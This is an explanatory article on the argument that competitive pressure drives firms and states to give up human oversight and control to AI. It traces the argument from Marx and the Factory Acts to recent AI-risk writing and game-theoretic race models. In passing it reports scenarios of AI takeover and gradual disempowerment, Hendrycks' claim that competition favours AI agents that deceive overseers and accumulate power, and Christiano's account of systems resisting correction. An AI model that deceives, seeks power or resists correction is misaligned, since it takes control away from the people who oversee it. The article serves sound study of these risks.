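# The argument that competition forces people to hand control to AI

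## The argument, its terms and its premises

According to the argument that competition forces people to hand control to AI, competitors, chiefly firms and states, gain an edge if they let AI systems act without waiting for a person. Those that wait lose ground until they do the same or disappear. Human control then shrinks even if every competitor would have preferred to keep it. Writers on AI risk gave the argument its present form, though versions of the idea go back to Marx.

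Suppose two lenders use the same AI system to judge loan applications. At the first, a loan officer reads and signs every decision before any money is paid out, so applicants wait two days for an answer. The second pays out as soon as the system decides, while one employee monitors the totals. It answers in a minute, at a lower cost per loan, and borrowers move to its quicker and cheaper offer. The first lender's manager believes that loan officers catch things that matter, and the second's privately agrees, but neither can afford to employ officers to review every loan if the other doesn't.

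Human control here means people's power to set a system's aims, to stop or correct it, and to take decisions back from it. Human oversight is narrower. It means reviewing, approving and monitoring, which is how people exercise that power over particular decisions. Loan officers who sign each loan are "in the loop", since no loan is made without their approval. An employee who watches on a screen as the system makes loans, and can only step in, is "on the loop". If that employee has the authority to halt the system but sees thousands of loans an hour and can't make sense of any of them, the control is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but nobody could use it.

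Both lenders have delegated execution to some degree. Their owners decide that the business should lend at a profit, and the AI works out how. Delegation of goal-setting means that the AI determines what the lender is trying to achieve, or that the owners lose the ability to change it. The performance gap is the automatic lender's advantage in speed, cost or quality. Selection is the process by which less successful firms or practices shrink, die out or give way to imitations of the successful ones. A manager acts under competitive compulsion if they drop oversight only because rivals do or would, and would keep it if rivals kept it too. Coordination is any arrangement, by agreement, law or repeated dealing, that lets rivals keep oversight together. Reinstatement is the return of human control over decisions that an organisation had automated, as would happen if the automatic lender rehired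 its loan officers.

### An outcome nobody wants

People can end up with an arrangement that all of them dislike. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a Newsweek report on ice hockey players who skated without helmets even after a stick had gravely injured one of them. One player called this foolish and said he went without a helmet "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who vote by secret ballot almost always favour such a rule. Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. If they were right, each player gains an advantage by going without one, whatever the others do, but once everyone does so the advantages cancel out and the danger remains.

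Schelling generalised the case into a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In his version, *n* people face the same choice between two options. One option is better for each person whatever the rest do, but each is also better off the more of the others reject it. There is some number *k*, greater than one, such that if at least *k* people hold back, they do better than if nobody had, even while the rest carry on. When *k* equals *n*, only an agreement that includes everybody is worthwhile. When *k* is smaller, a partial coalition benefits its members, though it benefits outsiders more. Schelling gives whaling as an example of a hopeless case, because if enough vessels hunt without limit, the others gain nothing from restraint, however many they are. For the lenders, *k* determines whether a handful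 of banks could agree to keep their loan officers and live with the competition, or whether only a law covering every bank would do.

Newsweek reported that hockey players also went without helmets out of vanity and fear of ridicule, not only because they were compelled to. Don Awrey vowed after the injury to wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but he kept playing without one.

### How its authors put it

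*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do now because these systems have always needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a more competitive substitute for people, decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Firms that maintain strict oversight would probably be at a significant, perhaps fatal, disadvantage. States that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation would risk losing power relative to other states.

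Kulveit and colleagues think people would not necessarily notice this and stop it, because the pressures spill over from one part of society to another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on swaying law and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them. The eventual loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible". They describe an absolute form of disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, and a relative form, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks.

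Less human involvement does not by itself mean less human control, though, because a company with no employees may still do exactly what its human owners want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing involvement leads to losing control because people whose work nobody needs can no longer exert pressure by striking, withholding taxes or refusing orders.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, emphasise speed. In their story, managers use AI software to automate their own jobs, and companies that insist on keeping human workers fall behind because they cannot match the prices of fully automated competitors. Nearly all companies either close or automate. Automation speeds up a company's internal work and also its deals with other automated companies, so automated companies prefer to trade with one another. The performance gap can therefore widen as more rivals automate. The reviewing lender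 would lose impatient borrowers at first, and later also the automated brokers that no longer deal with anyone who needs two days. By the end of the story, the companies pursue a blend of profit, size, market share and status that their software learned by imitating human executives, and people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. Critch and Russell present all this as fiction, which illustrates how such a process could happen but gives little indication of how likely it is.

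Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that people stop overseeing AI out of habit as much as because of competition. They check the AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save time. Instructions also become less specific. A firm that used to write detailed descriptions for its advertisements now asks for a new campaign based on past successes, and may also give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

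Hendrycks bases this on a general account of natural selection, which operates wherever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He applies these conditions to AI systems, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, predicts an ecosystem of competing AIs that people may find hard to control. Lenders also fit the conditions. Some review their loans and some do not, their practices mostly stay the same from year to year, and one kind may grow faster. But the conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them doesn't determine whether the lenders that review loans disappear in five years or last for a century.

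### The five premises

Put in order, these versions come to an argument with five premises, the last of which usually goes unstated.

1. Removing human oversight gives an actor a lasting performance gap over rivals that keep it.
2. Selection is strong enough to remove or convert those who forgo that advantage.
3. Rivals cannot coordinate to keep oversight together.
4. People cannot take back what they have handed over.
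5. What they hand over includes goals, and not only tasks.

By themselves, the premises about performance, selection and coordination support only the weaker conclusion that delegation rises, and rises further than the people delegating would like. The strong conclusion is that people permanently lose control they would have preferred to keep. The hockey players who go without helmets fit only the weaker conclusion, because their league can require helmets next season and none of them has given up the power to decide what game to play. Delegation also rises when firms automate willingly because it is profitable, so a count of automated decisions cannot establish that anyone was compelled to delegate, let alone that people have permanently lost control.

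The reviewing lender would not be under pressure to dismiss its loan officers if the performance gap closed, for example because they learned to check a loan in a minute or caught enough bad loans to cover their salaries. A good test would compare the same AI system with and without human approval, on the same work, and include the cost of mistakes. One comparison would not settle the matter, because the premise is about a *lasting* gap. The result would have to hold across successive generations of AI, and as people found cheaper ways to oversee it.

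A gap can also persist without driving anyone out. The reviewing lender might earn less than its rival for decades and still survive because it has loyal customers or patient owners. Economists can measure how long less productive firms survive in real industries and how quickly business moves from them to the leaders. They would also have to count imitation, because a manager who copies a rival out of fear, before losing any customers, removes oversight just as a bankruptcy would.

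Coordination would neutralize both. If a rule required every lender to review its loans, the automatic lender could not exploit its advantage, however large. Earlier agreements and laws that required rivals to give up something profitable are the natural test of whether coordination can work, especially those that rivals could profit from breaking. Kulveit and colleagues predict that the incentive to evade a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices. A historian could check this by comparing restrictions under which rivals gave up little with those under which they gave up a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if only some countries hold back, the strongest economies may end up being those whose populations have the least power.

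If people can take back the control they have handed over, the worst outcome is a bad period followed by a correction. It therefore matters whether organisations that automated decisions have returned them to people, how much money and effort that took, and whether anyone still knew how to do the work. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies together knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People intervened and undid the damage, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible. One successful return of decisions to people shows that control was recoverable in that case, but even many failed attempts can't prove that a loss is permanent. Those who accept the premise that lost control can't be regained therefore have to argue from indirect signs, such as decisions becoming harder and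 more expensive to take back.

That leaves goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, came close to stating this premise when he added a seventh assumption to the six core claims of Kulveit and colleagues. Owners will increasingly set AI systems up to act autonomously because that is more efficient, he wrote, and those who refuse will lose unless some active coordination prevents it. But autonomy in this sense is compatible with human goals. In Mowshowitz's own illustration, a person who wants some outcome gives an AI a preference for it and sets the AI free to pursue it, which means that a person chose the outcome. The question is whether that person can later choose another. (Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why the few people in charge would compete so hard that they lost power themselves.)

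Evidence for this premise would have to come from highly automated operations whose owners tried to change course. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. These are useful measures of delegation, but both could be very high while owners could still redirect the whole enterprise. Records of how often owners tried to redirect their operations, and how often they succeeded, would be better evidence.

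The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 33 percent. But the premises are not independent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a large performance gap enriches the companies that would lobby against coordination, and in Critch and Russell's story people cannot shut the automated companies down because those companies have replaced nearly everyone else. Anyone who accepts the early premises therefore has some reason to think the later ones more likely, so simply multiplying the probabilities probably makes the argument look weaker than it is.

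### Two arguments that resemble it

People might also give decisions to AI simply because it decides better. The research group AI Impacts makes this argument in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand them most decisions wherever competence matters, and the systems can often gain further decisions by manipulation. People thereby lose control of the future, which then turns out badly by human values. The AI systems may be superior in quality, cost or speed. The opening example is driving, where human control may soon become disadvantageous and rare.

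Managers might also hand control to AI without any rival, simply because they think it decides better. Imagine a country with a single lender. If competition were the only reason to delegate, its managers would keep their loan officers, because they prefer to and no rival could punish them for it. If they thought the AI a better judge of loans, they would let the officers go anyway. A rule that binds every lender would therefore free managers who delegated under competitive pressure, but those who delegated gladly would see it as a burden. The main counterargument that AI Impacts records is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. This counterargument also bears on the competition argument's premise about goals.

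AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists competition as a separate argument, called "multi-agent dynamics". AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* covers it more fully, with the example of a company that could switch to less dangerous pesticides, but only at a higher cost. If it switched, it might lose business to a seller that uses the cheap ones, which would leave nobody better off. AI Impacts adds that it knows of no case in which such competition ended in an existential catastrophe, and that AI could also improve these situations.

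The competition argument also resembles the fear that AI will seize power. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes a version of that fear in which developers build or select AI systems for competence, and the systems use it to gain power for goals at odds with human welfare. The competition argument does not require such goals. Mowshowitz points out that the AIs need not be misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or collude; it is enough that people keep granting them more authority to avoid falling behind. Hendrycks combines the two arguments. He argues that competition leads firms to relinquish control and also favours AI agents that deceive people and accumulate power, which then take further control from their overseers. A reader who doubts that AI systems will seek power can reject his claim about deceptive agents but still has to answer his claim about firms.

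## Earlier versions, from Marx to AI risk

Karl Marx applied the argument to factory owners in *Capital Volume One* (1867). Mills and potteries were ruining the health of their workers, many of them children. Marx blamed free competition, which he said imposed "external coercive laws" on every capitalist, so the harm did not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist".

Marx explains how the coercion works with a numerical example. Every workshop in a trade makes 12 articles a day. Materials cost sixpence an article, wages come to five shillings a day, and each article sells for a shilling (12 pence), so an owner takes in 12 shillings, spends 11 and keeps one. One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles a day with the same labour. He needs twice as many buyers, so he cuts his price to tenpence. He now takes in 20 shillings, spends 17 and keeps three. Marx doesn't work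 out the rivals' accounts, but they follow from his figures. If the rivals have to match the new price, their 12 articles bring in ten shillings and still cost 11, so they lose a shilling a day until they copy the method or close.

Once the other owners have all copied the new method, the price falls to ninepence and everybody's profit, including the pioneer's, is back to one shilling. But an owner who went back to the old method would now lose two shillings a day. So the premise about a lasting performance gap requires only that those who refuse the better method remain worse off, not that anyone stays ahead.

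### The length of the working day

An owner could also gain by making his workers work longer hours, and Marx had documentary evidence of this. In 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law. They deplored the conditions in their trade, including children's working hours, but said that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. Like Schelling's hockey players, they wanted a rule that would bind everyone, and Parliament soon brought the potteries under the Factory Acts.

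When the price of cotton rose, the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn all agreed to shorten hours for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun yarn and wove cloth, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to support them.

Workers faced the same problem as their employers. During the dispute over the ten-hour day, most of the men working overtime told the factory inspector Leonard Horner that they would much rather work ten hours for less pay. But so many people were out of work that others would immediately have taken their places if they had refused.

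Parliament regulated textile mills before the potteries, but took about fifty years to make the regulation work. Between 1802 and 1833 it passed five labour laws without funding their enforcement, and owners ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833 limited 13- to 18-year-olds to 12 hours a day and most younger children to eight, but let owners schedule those hours anywhere between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. Owners moved young workers in and out in relays, so inspectors could no longer tell how long anyone had worked. Some owners who had obeyed the Act then complained to Parliament about unfair competition from those who broke it.

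A new Act cut the maximum working day for women and young people to ten hours from May 1848, and many owners openly defied it. Some of these owners were also magistrates who tried such cases. An inspector rejected a mill owner named Eskrigge's plan for a relay system. A few months later, another cotton spinner came before the Stockport magistrates for using the same plan. Eskrigge, who headed the bench, acquitted him and then introduced the system in his own mill. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in one. In February 1850 a high court ruled that the wording of the law made it meaningless. That August, Parliament passed a rule that was much easier to check. Women and young people could work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, with the same mealtimes for everyone. They worked half an hour longer on weekdays than the ten-hour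 law had allowed, but the relays ended. Another Act closed a remaining gap for children in 1853.

This founding case supplies the premises about the performance gap, selection and rivals' inability to coordinate. It also shows where the coordination premise fails, because Parliament could impose limits that manufacturers could not impose on one another. Most of the pressure for the ten-hour law came from outside the competition. Workers campaigned for it for years. The manufacturers' political leaders promised to support it when they needed the workers' help to repeal the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and landowning Tories supported it against the manufacturers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away the kind of leverage the workers had.

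Some owners who cited competition were lying. In 1833, silk manufacturers claimed that a limit on children's hours would force their factories to stop, because they could not find enough older children. A later investigation found that this was a deliberate lie. The potters are more believable because they asked for a limit on themselves.

Marx's example does not support the other two premises, because Parliament reversed the lengthening of the working day and nobody had handed a decision to a machine. But he does suggest that competition affects people's aims, since he says its laws enter the capitalist's mind as "the directing motives of his operations".

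### Dependence, selection and speed

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) is an early source for the premise that people can't take back what they have handed over. It imagines a country that bans machinery so strictly that the narrator risks a trial over his watch, according to the science-fiction magazine Sci Phi Journal. An old Erewhonian treatise gives the reasons for the ban. Butler developed the treatise from his essay "Darwin among the Machines", which he rewrote in 1865 and again for the novel.

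In the treatise, Butler's philosopher grants that "those thrive best who use machinery wherever its use is possible with profit". This is the performance gap, and he thinks it traps people into depending on machines. He argues that people who lost all their machines would be extinct in six weeks, so it is already too late to abolish machinery altogether. He therefore wants to destroy every machine that people can do without, before they depend on those as well. The Erewhonians took his advice, so Butler's story also includes a collective remedy, though a drastic one.

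Max Weber stated the premise about selection bluntly in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905). He wrote that the market eliminates a manufacturer who keeps acting against its norms as surely as it puts a worker who won't adapt out of a job. But he recognized that selection can spread a way of doing business only after somebody has started it, and he looked to religion to explain how modern capitalism began.

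In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets can select for profitable behaviour even when nobody chose it for that reason. In his example, travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might think their drivers had planned well. Markets can likewise favour firms that drop oversight even if no manager worked out that doing so would be profitable. But in Alchian's account a firm needs only to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible one, so the lender that reviews every loan could survive too.

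Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), added the problem of speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people might lose control of a machine even if they could understand everything it does, because they would understand too late. Similarly, a driver with working brakes may see a wall too late to avoid hitting it. Wiener's argument does not depend on competition, but people with rivals have more to lose by slowing the machine down.

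Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) came closest to the premise about goals. Winner described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. A lender might buy software to help it serve a town's small businesses, find that the software is best at scoring salaried borrowers, and gradually switch to lending to them. The lender's goal would have changed even though nobody decided to change it and the software has no goals of its own. Dotson (2015) credits Winner with the first analysis of the political implications of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes.

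Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs, wrote two versions of the argument. In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), he suggested that people would never deliberately hand all power to machines but might drift into depending on them. They would accept the machines' decisions because those decisions brought better results, and eventually they could not survive switching the machines off. This version does not depend on competition, and is close to the argument from inferiority that AI Impacts describes. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in his 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy condemned the bombings but took the reasoning seriously, and proposed that researchers give up some dangerous lines of work. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), Kaczynski did rely on competition, arguing that organisations which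 pursue short-term power defeat those that hold back for the long term.

### The argument reaches AI

By 2000, different writers had stated all five premises, mostly while writing about other subjects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined several of them in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and asked where unchecked competition among advanced minds would lead. In one of his scenarios, people hand over one mental function after another to outside specialists that perform it better, until the economy is very productive but nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could steer evolution away from such results in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. In Schelling's terms, *k* equals *n*, meaning that coordination has to include everyone and a partial coalition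 achieves nothing that lasts.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) spread the idea beyond philosophy. Alexander collected cases, from arms races to fish farmers polluting the lake they share, in which competitors sacrifice something they all value because whoever sacrifices it gains an edge. He then asked why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people value, and gave four reasons. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that nobody has to compete hard. Bodies have limits, so even a slave owner must let his slaves eat and sleep. Companies have to please customers, and governments have to please voters. Finally, people sometimes coordinate. Alexander feared that technology would weaken the first three restraints, and thought it might either help or harm coordination. On this account, selection is a matter of degree, because the pressure on a firm to drop oversight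 depends on how many of these restraints remain.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) how people could lose control over which goals are pursued without anybody handing it over. Machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than safety, and a company can measure profit more easily than how much it helps its customers. As AI gets better at raising the measured number, the number becomes a worse measure of the real aim, and the systems that depend on it resist attempts to correct them. Competition matters less here than in the other versions, because a monopoly could make the same mistake.

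Andrew Critch returned to competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), which told a story about automated companies that he and Russell later used in *TASRA*. He added the idea of a "robust agent-agnostic process", which continues no matter which people or machines do the work. Such a process hardly changes if one company refuses to automate, and making one company's AI obedient does not solve the problem either. In 2023 Hendrycks applied the argument about selection to the AI systems themselves.

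None of these writers measured how strong the competition was. Bostrom and Critch built scenarios, Christiano made predictions, and Alexander collected examples from many fields, most of them unrelated to handing decisions to machines. They made the argument more complete, but the cotton mills and potteries are still this history's best-documented case of competition forcing people to act.

### When competition decides

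Meanwhile, scholars of technology had largely turned against this way of thinking. Allan Dafoe, who studied the dispute as an academic and went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, describes the change in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Winner, Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and others had written of technology almost as a force with a will of its own. Later sociologists studied how people had developed the bicycle or the aeroplane. They found rival designs, dead ends and people making decisions, and came to use "technological determinism" mainly as a term of abuse.

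Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) argued that both sides could be right, chiefly because they studied different scales. Someone who studies one workshop for a year will see people making choices, while someone who studies many societies over centuries will see patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. One example Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours is the spread of agriculture, which probably left the median person in worse health until the Industrial Revolution.

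Dafoe attributes such patterns to competition. When critics of determinism say that technology only opens a door, he replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

This mechanism works only if the technology gives its users a real military or economic advantage and those users can put pressure on everyone else, for instance by conquering them or taking their trade. The pressure also needs time to work. People have more room to choose where the advantage is small, where their rivals can't reach them, or where one authority governs all the rivals.

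Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that the recent AI versions leave out the room for opposition. He calls the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues technologically deterministic, because all its feedback makes matters worse and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The Factory Acts support his objection, since the treatment of workers produced the movement that restrained the owners. But he overstates it a little, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider people using the state to protect themselves, and explain why they expect companies to defeat the attempt.

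The mills are also a small test of Dafoe's conditions. Acts of Parliament did not bind foreign manufacturers, and owners insisted that the relay system was "the only possible plan" for keeping Britain's industrial supremacy under a ten-hour law. In 1855, according to a factory report that Marx quotes, Prussian factory hands worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones. If longer hours gave a large advantage, England should have come under pressure to lengthen its own. Instead, the regulated industries grew remarkably from 1853 to 1860, and Parliament extended the Acts to dye-works, lace-making and other trades. Foreign competition did not undo the limit in those years, perhaps because England's lead in machinery made up for shorter hours, or perhaps because exhausted people produced little in the extra time.

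## Game models of races that trade oversight for performance

Whether competitors can keep a restraint such as England's shorter working day depends on what they would gain and lose by dropping it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to work this out.

Suppose that each of the two lenders can keep human oversight (K) or remove it (R). If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one removes it, that lender earns 4 and the other earns nothing. If both remove it, neither has an edge and each earns 2. A lender without oversight also bears an expected loss *L* from the failures that its loan officers would have caught, which is the chance of such failures multiplied by their cost. One lender's earnings are then:

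| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival removes oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep oversight | 3 | 0 |
| Remove oversight | 4 − *L* | 2 − *L* |

If *L* is 0.5, a lender that removes oversight earns 3.5 instead of 3 when its rival keeps it, and 1.5 instead of 0 when its rival removes it too. Both lenders therefore remove oversight and earn 1.5 each, half of what they would have earned if both had kept it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *L* is below 1.

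If *L* is 1.5, each lender does best by doing whatever the other does. Keeping oversight earns 3 instead of 2.5 if the rival keeps it, but 0 instead of 0.5 if the rival has removed it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who will leave to chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Oversight is stable as long as each lender expects the other to keep it. If a manager thinks her rival will keep its officers with probability *x*, keeping her own earns 3*x* on average and dismissing them earns 2 − *L* + 2*x*. She should therefore keep them if *x* is more than 2 − *L*, which is 50 percent at a loss of 1.5 and 90 percent at a loss of 1.1.

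When *L* is above 2, keeping oversight is the best choice whatever the rival does.

The competition argument assumes that *L* is below 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep oversight does little in that case, because a lender that believed its rival would keep its officers could earn more by dismissing its own. Both lenders have to be bound by something else, such as a law or the prospect of dealing with each other again. If *L* is between 1 and 2, both may still drop oversight, but only because they mistrust each other, and a believable promise from each would be enough to prevent it.

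### Races to develop AI

Most formal models concern races to develop AI, not its use in ordinary business. In these models, safety work stands in for oversight because it prevents disasters but slows a team down. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its rules. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so a team can win by being more capable or less careful. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe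 win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every team's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level more than Δ lower, so winning would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up accepts defeat as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero if the lead is larger than the enmity. It rises with enmity. It also tends to rise with the number of teams, because the best two of many teams are usually closer together than two teams on their own.

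The danger is greater when teams know each other's capabilities. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, where the benefit of a safer victory balances the smaller chance of winning. If they know the capabilities, their average safety level equals their average lead of one third, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. With five teams, it rises from 80 to 83 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams that don't know the capabilities take no risk, but two that do still run an average risk of about 42 percent, because they sometimes discover that their capabilities are nearly equal. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman likewise found that more teams, enmity and information can each increase the danger.

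Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how uncertainty and information can encourage risky choices in technology races between states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms can race for ever if the risk is low, but do not race if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, whereas ignorance makes the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* safer. One likely reason for the difference is that Armstrong's teams choose once, without reacting to one another, while firms that hold back over a long period need to be able to tell that their rival is holding back too.

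In *To regulate or not* (2019, final version 2020), the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues examined when regulation would help. In their model, teams race over multiple rounds. Safe teams give up some of their payoff in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams avoid this loss and move faster, but risk a setback that falls on them alone. In a short race, the prize for finishing first matters far more than anything the teams earn along the way.

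Leaving aside the smaller sums, suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two unsafe teams then reach the prize in two thirds of the time two safe teams would take, so they do better unless the risk of a setback is above a third. But each team also has to consider its rival's choice. If the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe team can expect a quarter of the prize, while an unsafe team that avoids a setback can expect three quarters, and sooner. Being unsafe is then the better choice until the risk reaches 78 percent.

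A rule that forced both teams to be safe would therefore help them if the risk were between a third and 78 percent. Below a third, it would make both worse off, and above 78 percent, most teams would be careful anyway. Han and colleagues concluded that regulating every race could backfire, and that in some long races a regulator should even encourage risk-taking. These conclusions concern the teams' welfare, so if a setback also hurt bystanders, a rule would be worth having at lower risks.

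In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a budget between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI more or less dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size. In the model, mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

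### People and language models in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment, completed by 340 people, in which pairs played rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1.0 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 0.2 chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

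The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, or half of that in a tie. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. Losers ran no such risk. In a race of exactly nine rounds, a player can expect these points:

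| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always play Unsafe do slightly better than two who always play Safe. At the higher risk levels, the two Unsafe players do much worse than the two Safe ones. But a player who makes one Unsafe move against a rival who makes none wins the whole prize at little risk, so each player is tempted to be slightly less careful than the other.

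People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, contrary to the prediction Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before the experiment. A separate test of each person's appetite for gambles didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, which differed modestly from the others. Their regressions and discussion suggest that people in that group were less careful, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

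The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. This resembles the stag hunt, in which people cooperate if they expect others to.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just played Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. But this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant in the analysis that excluded players' first moves. A player who expects to lose can also earn more in every round by playing Unsafe, without risking a setback, so some of the switching may reflect the higher payoff rather than fear of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that both are associations and do not isolate causes.

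They also simulated a population of players who copy strategies that earn more. When selection is strong, so that players reliably switch to higher-earning strategies, always playing unsafe dominates at low risk, and starting safe and then copying the rival dominates at high risk. But to match what people did, they had to make selection very weak. At the best-fitting value, a player had only a 62 percent chance of switching to a strategy that earned 50 points more. An experiment this short can't show how quickly firms copy one another, but it gives little reason to assume that firms promptly abandon a strategy that earns less.

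Fernández Domingos and Han also took part in a replication with language models, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). It compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. People played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Each model tended to stick to a few patterns of play, while people used all eleven that the researchers identified. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is a sensible response to the payoffs if the rival does the same.

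The share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the prompt's description of a company's executive changed from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks. At least in this game, a firm that let a language model decide how much care to take would largely determine the decision by choosing the model and writing the prompt.

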